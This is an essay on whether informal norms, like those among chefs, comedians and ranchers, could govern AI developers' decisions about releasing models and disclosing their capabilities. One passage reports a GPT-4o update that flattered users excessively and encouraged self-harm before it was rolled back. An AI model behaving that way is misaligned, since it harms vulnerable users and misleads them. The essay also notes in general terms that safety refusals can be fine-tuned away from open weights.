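# Can informal professional norms govern AI model release and capability disclosure without legal force?

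## What are informal norms, and which decisions of AI developers would they govern?

An informal norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group enforce on each other, without the state. French chefs use such rules to protect recipes, stand-up comedians use them to protect jokes, and security researchers use them to hold software companies to deadlines. Developers of advanced AI systems make decisions that affect many other people and that legislation mostly leaves to them. Whether informal norms could govern those decisions depends partly on what such norms are and what the developers have to decide.

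Suppose a company tests a newly trained model and finds that it can give serious help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. The company can disclose what it found or keep quiet. It can sell access to the model, give the model away, or withhold it. American law has only begun to address these choices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that California and New York require developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents. Those requirements largely leave the company to decide whether to release the model, in what form, and how much of its research to explain.

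On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two of the leading American developers, announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The companies cited no law requiring any of this. For the testing itself they appealed to "best practice in cryptography", the kind of phrase people use to describe a professional norm.

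### Norms, habits, promises and laws

Perzanowski and Darling's introduction to a collection of studies of creators who manage without intellectual property law defines social norms as obligations that people enforce "through private interactions rather than by the state". Their example is mobile phone use in a cinema. A legislature could make texting during a film an offence. The owner could block the signal, or charge more for seats where phones are allowed. If the rest of the audience glares and shushes instead, they are enforcing a norm. The glare is a sanction, meaning a penalty that others impose on someone who breaks a rule. Other sanctions include gossip, refusal to do business, and loss of access to something the offender needs.

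Informal norms differ from law and self-regulation in who enforces them. *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, by the law professor Ellickson, starts with an incident at the 2014 World Cup, when the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit an Italian defender, Giorgio Chiellini. Brazilian prosecutors could have charged Suárez, which would have been law, but they did not. Opponents could have roughed him up in later games, though there is no sign that they did. That would have been the enforcement of an informal norm, whether it came from Chiellini or from other players. Instead FIFA, the association that runs the tournament, banned him from football for four months and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. This was self-regulation, because an organisation applied its own written rules to the people under its authority.

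A norm also differs from a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everybody does, but not because others expect it. If AI developers tend to launch models on weekdays, that is a habit, and a company that launched on a Sunday would face no disapproval or other sanction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reducing norms to sanctions, because anthropologists have described norms that carry none and because people often follow a norm when nobody could catch them breaking it. It draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think they should follow it too. This seems right for individuals, including company employees, some of whom would refuse to work on a project they thought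 disgraceful. But conscience is a weak constraint on a firm under competitive pressure, and sanctions are the part of a norm that an outsider can look for.

The rules that AI companies have written down so far are mostly voluntary commitments, which are promises that may carry no sanction. In 2023 the White House obtained eight such promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty for non-compliance and often have no one to monitor it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the harsher criticism that the laboratories design such commitments, define the risks they cover, choose the criteria for judging success, and revise them unilaterally. A promise of this kind is a statement of intent until other people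 come to treat breaking it as something to punish, at which point it can become a norm.

Industry self-regulation goes a step further, because the participating firms set standards for one another. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), enforcement rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between pairs of firms. Reputation and pressure between firms are much weaker than FIFA's powers over footballers. The paper counts the White House promises as self-regulation, but it seems better to keep the two apart, since a company can make a promise to a government without giving its competitors any say over whether it has kept that promise.

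Law is what the state enforces, but informal norms can also depend on law. Perzanowski and Darling mention a cinema in Texas that throws out customers who keep texting, which it can do because trespass law backs it. Contract law or the threat of new legislation could similarly support a norm among AI developers.

### Three decisions

One decision a developer makes is what research to publish. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a 2022 proposal by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, treats publishing a paper as a form of release, because a paper with enough detail to reproduce a model could be as useful as the model to a reader with a great deal of money and computing power. It adds that papers rarely contain enough detail in practice, and that the reader would also want the code, the training data and the computers. The danger of a paper therefore depends on what it leaves out and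 who reads it. This makes a simple rule difficult, since a paragraph that is harmless when a student reads it may be useful to a government laboratory.

The next decision is whether to release the model's weights. A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of its two models has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Its file is about 61 gibibytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

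Most of the leading companies keep that file on their own computers and sell access through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Customers receive only the model's answers. Because the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model overnight. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download, run and modify.

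*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A developer can take down its own copy of such a model, but it has no reliable way to recall copies that others have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that open-weight developers also cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

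The safeguards are also weaker once the file is released. Filters that screen questions and answers sit outside the model, so a user who runs it at home can leave them off. Refusals trained into the weights last longer, but a user can wear them away by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". When OpenAI released its own open-weight models, it acknowledged that users could fine-tune away the refusals and said that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

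Model release can take several forms between total secrecy and total openness. The table follows the scheme in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Everything |
| Staged | Wider access, or larger versions, at each step | Stop before the next step |
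| Hosted | A chat window or similar interface | Monitor use, change the model, shut out users |
| API | Access for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | The same, and limit the rate of use |
| Downloadable | The weights, on their own machines | Offer a new version, which users may ignore |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | The same |

Restricted release, in which only selected users get the model, can be combined with several of these forms. It works best when the developer keeps the weights because, as Solaiman observes, one approved user can pass a downloadable model to anybody. Leaks can also undermine staged release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, which leaked within 12 days.

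Making a model available also doesn't mean that everyone can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000. That would stop a lone amateur who had to buy the hardware, but not a state, and anyone can rent processors by the hour. The cost of running a model is therefore a poor substitute for a decision about whether to release it.

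When a model has a dangerous capability, its developer faces two choices that are easy to confuse: whether to tell anyone what the model can do, and whether to let anyone use it. Anthropic and OpenAI told the public about their cryptographic findings while the models that produced them remained unreleased. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta did the opposite, releasing its most advanced models of the time with open weights but publishing no assessment of them against its own safety framework. A company may also inform only a government, or warn the people whose systems are at risk before telling the public.

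### Withholding and revealing

Under some norms, developers would withhold things, such as instructions for an attack or the weights of a model that can carry one out, and under others they would disclose things, especially bad test results and accidents. In the White House commitments, companies promised both to protect their unreleased weights and to report publicly on what their models could do and how they had tested them.

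The two demands can conflict, because an account of a dangerous capability that is detailed enough for outsiders to check may also be detailed enough for an attacker to learn from. The joint statement on cryptography was a compromise between them. Readers learned that the weaknesses exist and that newer government-approved standards do not share them, which is what a defender most needs to know, but not enough to judge for themselves how serious the weaknesses are.

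A developer that breaks a norm to withhold research or model weights usually does so in public, because anyone can see who posted the paper online or uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. Lax security is the exception, since outsiders can't tell how well a company guards its weights until someone steals them. When Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they were keeping their promise to secure their weights, 11 got zero.

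But a zero on that scale means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its word. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. Every norm of disclosure is hard to check in this way, because a company breaches it by saying nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent company got an alarming test result, got a reassuring one, or never ran the test. If the model is fully closed, they may not even know that there is something to ask about. Gossip, the easiest sanction to apply, can't start until an employee talks or an outsider gets to test the model.

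A harmful release is harder to repair than a failure to disclose. Developers cannot recall model weights once they are public, so punishing a developer can only deter later releases. A company that has withheld a test result can still publish it a month later, although the people who needed the warning will have gone without it for that month.

### What would count as governing

A norm governs a decision if developers act differently than they would from self-interest alone, and continue to do so when it puts them at some disadvantage. Self-interest here must mean the interest a company would have if nobody else cared whether it followed the norm. Sanctions influence companies through fear of consequences such as losing customers or staff, and a company that complies out of that fear is also protecting itself. Under a broader definition of self-interest, no norm with sanctions could count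 as governing a decision.

The second half of the test, about acting against one's own interest, separates norms from conventions. In a convention, each party gains by doing what the others do. A developer that shared its weights in a file format nobody else could open would mainly hurt itself, so the common formats need no enforcement. Following a norm, by contrast, is "almost never in the immediate interest of the individual", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

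This rules out much apparent compliance. A company whose business is selling access to its model has a commercial reason to keep the weights secret, and would do so even if the model were harmless. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse among the reasons developers withhold parts of their systems. It would be stronger evidence of a norm if a company that normally releases its weights held one model back while its rivals were releasing theirs. For norms to reveal, the stronger evidence is a company publishing an embarrassing result just before a launch. Publishing a frightening result is weaker evidence, because it can also advertise the model's power.

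It is hard to know what a company would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on how they carried out their commitments, partly so that outsiders can see whether the commitments changed anything. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI probably gave up some scientific credit by withholding the methods. But both companies are hurrying to replace the cryptography in their own systems, and both were consulting the US government throughout. Ordinary prudence, or a wish to stay on good terms with the government, would also explain why they withheld the methods.

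A norm can also change behaviour without producing compliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving and whose norms required them to share food. They hunted alone so that nobody would be there to claim a share, which let them avoid sharing without openly refusing. Similarly, a developer that expects trouble for hiding dangerous capabilities can avoid testing for them. It would then have no results to hide, and anyone judging the norm by the number of concealed results would count the norm as a success.

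## How do chefs and comedians enforce rules without courts?

An AI developer can evade a disclosure norm by never running the test that would produce the result. Chefs and comedians have less room for evasion, because copied dishes appear on menus and comedians tell stolen jokes to audiences. Both trades practise norms-based intellectual property, which is control over creative work based on a community's norms instead of patents, copyright or contracts. Studies of the two trades describe in detail how they enforce norms without courts, but contain much less evidence about how often people obey them.

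### Recipes

Ambitious chefs depend on new dishes. The Michelin guide treats regular invention as a major criterion for awarding stars to restaurants, and losing a star can cut a restaurant's sales by as much as half. The law does little to protect these dishes from copying. Recipes are seldom novel enough to patent, and copyright covers the text and pictures of a cookbook but not the ingredients, proportions and methods. Trade secrecy law could protect a technique that diners can't see, but suing is difficult and expensive.

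Fauchart and von Hippel (2008), in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, set out to learn what chefs do instead. They approached twelve accomplished chefs working near Paris, and ten agreed to take part, seven in person and three by email. None of the ten could recall a chef suing over a recipe. All of them described the same three rules, which nobody had written down:

- A chef must not copy another chef's recipe exactly. Creative variations are acceptable. Nobody can say precisely how much variation is enough, but chefs think they know a copy when they see one.
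- A chef who receives secret information from a colleague must not pass it on without permission. The colleague doesn't need to ask for secrecy.
- A chef must credit the author of a significant recipe.

The ban on copying protects dishes that secrecy could not, since a skilled rival could reproduce many valuable dishes from public information alone. The rule against passing on secrets lets a chef help one colleague without informing the whole trade. The rule on credit gives chefs a reason to publish, because a chef whose name stays attached to a dish can use it to attract customers.

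Chefs told Fauchart and von Hippel that they punish offenders by gossiping about them, thinking less of them, and refusing to answer their questions. One interviewee supplied a letter that a famous chef had written to a former employee, who had presented the chef's recipes on television without naming him. In it, the chef accused the man of "rare ingratitude" and asked him to give credit in future. He also made the rebuke public by sending copies to several colleagues.

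To find out whether chefs enforce the rules, Fauchart and von Hippel mailed questionnaires to 485 chefs recognised by the Michelin guide. They got 104 back, of which 94 were usable. About 90% of respondents had received at least one request for information from a colleague in the past year.

The questionnaire asked each chef to recall the latest such request he had granted and the latest he had refused, and to answer the same questions about both. If chefs enforce the norms, they should have expected better behaviour from the colleagues they helped than from those they turned away. The table shows how strong the evidence for this was. The significance level is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if chefs' expectations had no connection with their decisions.

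| What the chef expected of the colleague | Chefs in the analysis | Significance level (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Would not copy the recipe exactly | 61 | p < 0.0035 |
| Would ask permission before passing the information on | 65 | p < 0.063 |
| Would credit the chef as author | 72 | p < 0.014 |

The evidence on copying is strong and the evidence on credit is fairly good. The result on passing on secrets is the weakest. Fauchart and von Hippel describe all three results as significant, but this one meets only the looser 10% standard, not the usual 5%. Its weakness is a little surprising, because a chef who hands over a secret has an obvious reason to care whether the recipient will keep it. The tests were one-tailed, meaning that they counted only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would roughly double each p-value. The table doesn't show how large the differences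 were, although the link was strongest when the information was valuable.

Fauchart and von Hippel point out two problems with their own study. A chef who refused to share information with a colleague may decide afterwards that the colleague was untrustworthy, and answer the questionnaire accordingly. To reduce this risk, they did not tell the chefs that the study was about norms, and they scattered the relevant questions among others. They also had data only from the people who gave or withheld information, so they know whom chefs distrusted, but not whether those colleagues had copied anything or would have.

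They also concede that a chef who refuses a likely copier may just be protecting his own recipe, but they argue that the motive doesn't matter because a suspected offender loses access to information either way. The motive does matter for deciding what kind of enforcement the survey found. Its questions were about what the colleague would do with this chef's information, so the answers don't show whether chefs were punishing someone for wronging the profession or being careful with their own property. The interviews are better evidence of punishment, since chefs there spoke of cutting off a copier altogether.

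In one Australian case, chefs and food enthusiasts punished a chef for copying dishes, although he had taken nothing from most of them. In March 2006, an Australian chef working in New York noticed that dishes on the website of Interlude, a Melbourne restaurant, looked identical to those of well-known American restaurants. He posted links to photographs of both on eGullet, an online forum. Interlude's chef, Robin Wickens, took his own pictures down and replied that chefs naturally imitate and develop what they see. Most people who responded on the forum condemned Wickens, and newspapers reported the story. The forum's managers closed the discussion after five days. Wickens apologized by letter to two of the American chefs for failing to credit them.

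### Jokes

Copyright formally covers jokes, but Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, found no copyright lawsuits between rival comedians. Most comedians can't afford to sue. Copyright also protects a joke's wording but not its idea, so a thief can reword the joke and keep the idea. Copying is also hard to prove, because two people may think of the same joke after reading the same news.

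Oliar and Sprigman held long telephone interviews with 19 working comedians at different levels of success, and promised them anonymity. They picked half at random from a list on Comedy Central's website, and found the rest through a comedians' group on MySpace or personal contacts. They estimate that the United States has perhaps 3,000 working comedians. Many of them never meet, so this is a much looser community than a village or a religious sect.

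When a comedian performs a stolen routine, another comedian is quite likely to notice, even if the victim isn't in the room. A typical bill has several performers, sometimes eight or ten, and they often watch one another, partly out of curiosity and partly to catch thefts from themselves, their friends or the classics.

The victim usually then confronts the suspect in private. He points out the similarities, explains how long he has been performing the routine, and may name people who saw it. Sometimes the suspect admits the theft and promises to stop. A few interviewees had learned from a colleague's complaint that they had unknowingly absorbed someone else's material. If both comedians seem to have invented the joke independently, they may agree not to tell it on the same bill, or to tell it in different parts of the country. Often one of them drops it as a courtesy. Whoever performs a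 joke on television first generally owns it. According to the interviewees, most disputes end at this stage.

If the two comedians can't agree, the victim bad-mouths the suspected joke thief. This hurts because comedians recommend one another for work and care what their colleagues think. Robin Williams, who faced accusations of joke theft for years, told *Playboy* in 1992 that he had used some lines by accident and had paid for them. He had stopped going to comedy clubs because he was tired of the looks other comedians gave him.

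The victim can also refuse to appear on the same bill as the suspect, and friends may join the boycott. Several interviewees had told booking agents that they would not perform on the same night as someone they considered a thief. One refusal is a minor inconvenience for a club, but if many comedians refuse, the club has to choose between booking the suspect and booking them.

At this point the dispute reaches the bookers, the agents who decide which comedians get work at a club. Bookers are intermediaries, meaning people whose services a group's members need. One interviewee described what would happen to a known thief who wanted a middle spot on the bill at a club in Omaha. The club's booker would probably have heard about him and would not take his calls. He would end up in bars that put on comedy one night and karaoke the next.

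Some comedians whose jokes are stolen go directly to the club and the audience. One comedian worked at a club in Akron, and six months later another performer did ten minutes of his act there, word for word. When the first comedian found out, he spoke to the owner, then went on stage, told the audience what had happened and performed the same ten minutes himself. The club fired the other comedian, who never worked there again.

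Comedians also tell stories of joke thieves being punched. None of the 19 interviewees had taken part in such violence or seen it, though some expressed a measure of approval for it. *From Corn to Norms*, Oliar and Sprigman's (2009) reply to critics of their study, describes the violence as a threat that comedians rarely carry out. The stories may still deter people from stealing jokes.

Comedians generally think disputes over stolen jokes should stay within the trade. In February 2007, at the Comedy Store in Los Angeles, Joe Rogan accused Carlos Mencia of stealing jokes. Mencia came on stage to deny it and attributed the accusation to jealousy. Viewers watched recordings of the quarrel and related clips more than two million times. Some comedians congratulated Rogan for standing up to theft, some objected to his doing it in public, and a few did both.

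### How often do comedians obey?

The interviewees insisted that joke theft is uncommon, that few offenders repeat it, and that the persistent thieves are a handful of people everyone can name. They may be right, but 19 interviews can't establish it. Oliar and Sprigman call their research exploratory and say they cannot guarantee a representative sample. The main problem is that comedians can report only the thefts they know about, and a larger sample would not solve that. The interviewees also said that a skilled thief rewrites what he takes, which makes theft hard to distinguish from coincidence. To measure the compliance rate, someone would have to compare a large sample of performances with earlier material and judge which similarities were thefts.

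Counting accusations would not help much either. Patrick Reilly's later study of stand-up, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Which comics are accused of joke theft?* (2018), found that accusations depend on who the comedian is as well as on what he did. In borderline cases, comedians are more vulnerable if they seem to be in it for the money, have behaved badly before, or perform poorly. The most vulnerable are those who sell well but have little respect from their peers. Reilly concludes that the norm works more as a way to frame events than as a fixed rule. On that account, some punishment falls on unpopular comedians who may have done nothing wrong, while respected ones get the benefit of the doubt.

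The history of stand-up offers some indirect evidence that the norm against joke theft changes behaviour. Until about 1960, comedians freely took one another's jokes, a practice they called the "corn exchange", and competed mainly on delivery. As the norm grew stronger, they put more effort into original and personal material. The legal scholar Michael Madison suggested that the long-playing record, which gave comedians room for longer routines, might explain the change instead. Oliar and Sprigman reply that comedy records had existed for more than fifty years by then, and that a longer record could just as easily have held more one-liners. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. They think the norm and the market for comedy each drove changes in the other.

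### Why bystanders have to join in

Punishing a thief can hurt the punisher. A chef who stops talking to a colleague loses whatever that colleague might have taught him, and a comedian who refuses to share a bill with a joke thief may lose a night's pay. Victims have a grievance that makes up for the loss, but bystanders don't, so they seem to do better by leaving enforcement to others. If every bystander thinks this way, only victims will punish.

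For an answer, Fauchart and von Hippel turn to *The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001), which uses game theory to study third-party punishment, or punishment by people whom the breach did not harm. Its main example is a group whose members meet repeatedly in pairs and choose each time whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over time, members drop strategies that score badly and adopt those that score well.

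Suppose almost everyone in the group plays tit for tat, which means they cooperate at first and then copy the other person's last move. A few members are more lenient and retaliate only after someone cheats them twice in a row. While everyone is cooperating, nobody can tell the two kinds of player apart.

If a newcomer cheats in the first round and plays tit for tat after that, a strict player retaliates in the second round, the newcomer retaliates in the third, and the two keep taking turns cheating each other. The strict player alternates between 0 and 5 points, an average of 2.5 a round. A lenient player overlooks the first offence, getting 0 points in that round and 3 in every round afterwards. With these payoffs, leniency scores better whenever the chance of another round is above two-thirds. If people copy the most successful strategy, they will become lenient, and the group will lose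 the strict players who were keeping cheats in check.

Bendor and Swistak prove that this weakness is general. Their result covers any repeated two-person game in which what one player should do depends on the other, and in which the future matters enough. In these games, no fixed strategy that responds only to how the other person has treated you is stable under every process by which successful strategies might spread. To be stable in this sense, a strategy must also consider how people treat third parties.

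Punishing the lenient players for tolerating the newcomer raises the same problem, because someone who punishes the newcomer but stays on good terms with the lenient players will score better than someone who punishes both. The group would then have to punish that person too, and so on without end.

Bendor and Swistak escape the regress with a rule they call conformity. Everyone starts as a friend and remains one by cooperating with all friends and refusing to cooperate with any foe. Anyone who breaks the rule becomes a foe. Cooperating with a cheat therefore carries the same penalty as cheating, and nobody has to work out who failed to punish whom. Bystanders now punish out of self-interest, because they would lose more by not punishing. The rule can also allow for forgiveness, as long as the offender first loses enough to cancel what he gained. With the payoffs above, and if members value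 the future enough, the sturdiest rules of this type can hold once about two-thirds of the group follow them.

The same mechanism can support wasteful norms. Bendor and Swistak show that a group can be stable when its members cooperate only rarely and punish anyone who departs from that pattern. Efficient norms survive larger numbers of deviants, but stability alone is no evidence that a norm is beneficial.

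Fauchart and von Hippel summarise Bendor and Swistak's theorem as saying that a norm remains stable only if everyone must punish both offenders and those who fail to punish them. This overstates the theorem. Bendor and Swistak looked for strategies that survive under every process of change, and they note that tit for tat can survive under some processes if people care enough about conforming. Their model also assumes that members know how everyone has treated everyone else, which is a demanding assumption for a group of 3,000 comedians.

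The two trades fit part of the model. Bystanders do help enforce the norms. Comedians watch for thefts from their friends, allies join boycotts, and bookers turn away thieves who took nothing from them. There is much less evidence that anyone punishes bystanders who stay out of it. The sanctions that comedians described to Oliar and Sprigman fall on the thief, not on colleagues who keep working with him. The closest thing to a penalty for tolerating theft is comedians' refusal to share a bill with the thief, which can leave a club without its other acts if it insists on booking him.

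One explanation is that bystanders in these trades can often punish offenders with little sacrifice. Gossip takes almost no effort, and many people enjoy it. A chef who refuses to give a recipe to a suspected copier also protects the recipe. Bystanders who would gain almost nothing by shirking need little threat to make them join in. The threat matters more when punishing requires a larger sacrifice, as it does for a club owner who would have to turn away a popular act.

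### What kitchens and comedy clubs have in common

Chefs and comedians detect copying in the course of their ordinary work. Comedians are already in the club waiting for their turn, and chefs pay attention to what other restaurants serve. A famous chef may not need to complain. "The community knows my style and can recognize when someone is copying me," one told Fauchart and von Hippel.

Both groups also control something their members need. Chefs need information, which they exchange as favours. When the surveyed chefs had granted a request, 22 expected the colleague to be more willing to help them in future and 4 expected the colleague to be less willing. When they had refused, 23 expected the colleague to be less willing and 2 expected the colleague to be more willing. The rest expected no change, mostly because the two chefs already had an established exchange. A chef whom others stop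 trusting drops out of this exchange. Comedians need recommendations, colleagues who will share a bill with them, and the good opinion of their peers.

Enforcement also reaches further when outsiders cooperate. Chefs depend on this less because each can refuse to share their own information, though a forum and then newspapers spread the complaint about Interlude beyond a few kitchens. Comedians depend heavily on outsiders because they don't own the stages. Many bookers used to be comedians, and interviewees told Oliar and Sprigman that people who earn little from booking comedy do it because they love the craft and don't want to hire thieves. Other club owners will overlook a theft if the thief can fill the room.

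## Under what conditions do informal norms hold, and when do they fail?

A comedian who draws large audiences may still get stage time even if other comedians disapprove of him. Enforcement in the two trades has limits, and two other groups help show where they are. Ranchers in northern California controlled stray cattle through norms that worked on nearly everyone, but not on one stubborn neighbour. American doctors lost a norm against patenting drugs but kept a similar one against patenting medical procedures.

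### Stray cattle in Shasta County

Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied how landowners in rural Shasta County, California, dealt with damage by one another's livestock. In "closed range" areas, a cattle owner was legally liable for any damage his animals did while trespassing, but in "open range" areas he was generally not liable if they had strayed by accident onto unfenced land. The landowners mostly ignored this difference. Nearly all thought a rancher should keep his animals off a neighbour's grass, whatever the law said. An insurance adjuster whose company covered most of the county's ranchers could not remember a single rancher claiming for trespass damage in twenty years of work.

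Landowners also expected one another to put up with small losses. Someone who found a stray telephoned its owner, and might then feed the animal for weeks or months without charging. Neighbours could be this generous because they also dealt with one another over water, fence repairs, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department, and expected to keep doing so for years. Each kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. When cattle belonging to a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis got into a neighbour's hay and cost him $300 to $500, Ellis offered him hay from his own barn. The neighbour declined, partly because he preferred to have Ellis owe him.

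Neighbors first gossiped about people who let their animals stray too often. If gossip failed, victims felt entitled to drive the animals somewhere inconvenient for the owner or to threaten to kill the animals. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, although killing livestock is a crime in California.

None of this worked on Ellis for long. He did not care what the owners of small plots nearby thought of him. They complained to the county cattlemen's association, expecting him at least to want the respect of other large ranchers, but he did not care about that either. The association's president explained that Ellis was still a relative newcomer after a decade there. Eventually a neighbour seized three of his cattle, fed them for three months and sent him a bill. Ellis refused to pay, the neighbour sued,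 and Ellis's insurer settled for $400. The neighbour also led a campaign to have the county close the range.

### Seven conditions

Gossip could not discipline Ellis because he wanted nothing that his neighbours' good opinion could give him. Putting his case beside those of the comedians, chefs and doctors suggests seven conditions that make an informal norm more likely to hold:

1. Members are few and expect to keep dealing with each other. Most Shasta ranchers fit this description. Ellickson found that those who turned their cattle loose in the mountains each summer were less scrupulous, perhaps because their dealings with the people whose land the animals reached were simpler and shorter-lived. Raustiala and Sprigman (2019), in *When Are IP Rights Necessary?*, reviewed research on creative trades that make little use of intellectual property law. They concluded that modest size helps a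 trade to develop the shared professional identity on which its norms rest.
2. Breaches are visible. Comedians catch thieves by watching one another perform. Oliar and Sprigman heard that joke theft is more common on cruise ships and at corporate events, where other comedians are less likely to see the act.
3. The group controls something members want. Comedians need recommendations and chefs need advice, so their colleagues can punish them by withholding it.
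4. Bystanders join in punishing. Strandburg (2009), in *Who's in the Club?*, a reply to the comedian study, treats this as the behaviour that a theory of norms has to explain.
5. The gain from one breach is small next to the sanction. According to Raustiala and Sprigman, most of the trades in which researchers have found strong norms are ones where a new idea costs little to produce. They suspect that a bad reputation would not deter copying in drug development or blockbuster films, where innovation is extremely expensive.
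6. Everyone able to do the act belongs to the group. Doctors could keep other doctors from patenting drugs, but had no hold over drug companies.
7. Members agree on the rule. Oliar and Sprigman argue that enforcement outside the courts works only if the whole community can tell who owns a joke. This would explain why comedians use such crude rules. If one comedian thinks of a premise and another supplies the punchline, the first owns the entire joke.

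A norm can survive without fully meeting every condition. Working comedians are too numerous and scattered to fit the first condition well. Oliar and Sprigman call them an "intermediate-knit" group, borrowing a term for people who often deal with strangers but in front of others they know. News of a theft spreads well enough among comedians to partly make up for how scattered they are.

People can also agree on a rule only in part. Some of the interviewed comedians thought taking a joke was less serious if the performer credited its author on stage, while others thought credit made no difference. Most objected to taking a joke and sending a cheque afterwards, though many of them admitted they would cash the cheque. Accounts of the chefs' rule differ as well. The French chefs whom Fauchart and von Hippel interviewed ruled out exact copying, but Raustiala and Sprigman describe leading chefs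 as comfortable with it if the copier gives credit. Their example is the New York chef David Chang, who named the inventor of a dish on his menu.

The conditions also apply to companies. Raustiala and Sprigman recount Robert Spoo's history of nineteenth-century American publishing. American law left most foreign books unprotected, so any publisher could have printed them without paying. The competing publishers developed a system called trade courtesy, under which they paid foreign authors and divided the foreign books among themselves, first come, first served. The authors may still have received less than copyright would later give them, but the case shows that companies can restrain one another without legal force.

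The list is weakened by the fact that researchers have mostly studied groups whose norms work. Raustiala and Sprigman base part of their point about cheap innovation on the topics that scholars have covered most. If nobody has looked hard for norms in expensive industries, the absence of such norms from the literature proves little. The evidence is therefore stronger that these conditions help norms hold than that norms require them.

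### When breaking the rule pays

Comedians, as Strandburg describes them, have a long-term interest in a norm that benefits them all and a short-term interest in stealing a good joke. The theory of repeated games offers a simple way to compare the two. A member who cares only about his own gains and losses will comply if

G ≤ p · δL / (1 − δ)

Here G is the one-off gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance of detection, and L is the offender's loss from the sanction in each period, such as a month or a year. The weight δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the offender values the next period relative to the present one.

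The right-hand side is the expected loss from punishment. Suppose the sanction begins in the period after the breach and never ends. The first loss is worth δL today, the next is worth δ²L, and so on, for a total of δL / (1 − δ). Multiplying by p accounts for the chance that nobody notices the breach.

Most of the conditions affect one of these quantities. Visibility determines p. L depends on how much the group controls and how many bystanders help withhold it. δ is high for people who expect to deal with one another for years and low for someone who may soon leave the group.

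The numbers in the table are invented. The first row could describe a rancher tempted to save money on a fence. The second could describe a company that stands to win a large market by breaking a rule and is unsure whether it will exist in a few years.

| Situation | G | p | L | δ | Expected cost of punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, long future | 10 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.9 | 21.6 | Comply |
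| Large gain, uncertain future | 100 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.7 | 9.3 | Breach |
| The same, with certain detection | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 11.7 | Breach |
| The same, with a much heavier sanction | 100 | 0.8 | 54 | 0.7 | 100.8 | Comply |

The norm in the first row is robust, since the rancher would still comply if the chance of detection fell to 40%. In the second row, the gain is more than ten times the expected cost. Better monitoring barely helps, because the company would gain far more than it lost even if it were certain to be caught. For the company to comply, the group would have to make the sanction more than ten times heavier, or the company would have to care much more about the future, with δ rising from 0.7 to about 0.96.

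The formula makes punishment look stronger than it often is, because it assumes that the group never forgives. If the rancher's neighbours shunned him for only three periods, his expected loss would fall from 21.6 to about 5.9, and he would gain more than that by breaking the rule. They would have to shun him for six periods to deter him. A group that soon forgets the offence, or soon needs the offender again, can fail to enforce a rule that should hold according to the formula.

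The formula also leaves out conscience. When one Shasta rancher's cattle destroyed a neighbour's corn, the rancher had to press the neighbour to accept payment. The rancher told Ellickson that he "felt responsible".

Oliar and Sprigman concede that damage to reputation may not deter comedians who are just starting out, about to retire, famous or misanthropic. A beginner has little reputation to lose, and a comedian near retirement has a low δ. A misanthrope doesn't mind disapproval, so his L is low, as Ellis's was.

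Famous comedians are the most serious exception because their thefts reach the largest audiences. Interviewees told Oliar and Sprigman that a boycott seldom works when the alleged thief is more popular than the victim. Audiences don't enforce the norm either. Interviewees who thought any of the audience cared about originality put the share at 10% to 20%.

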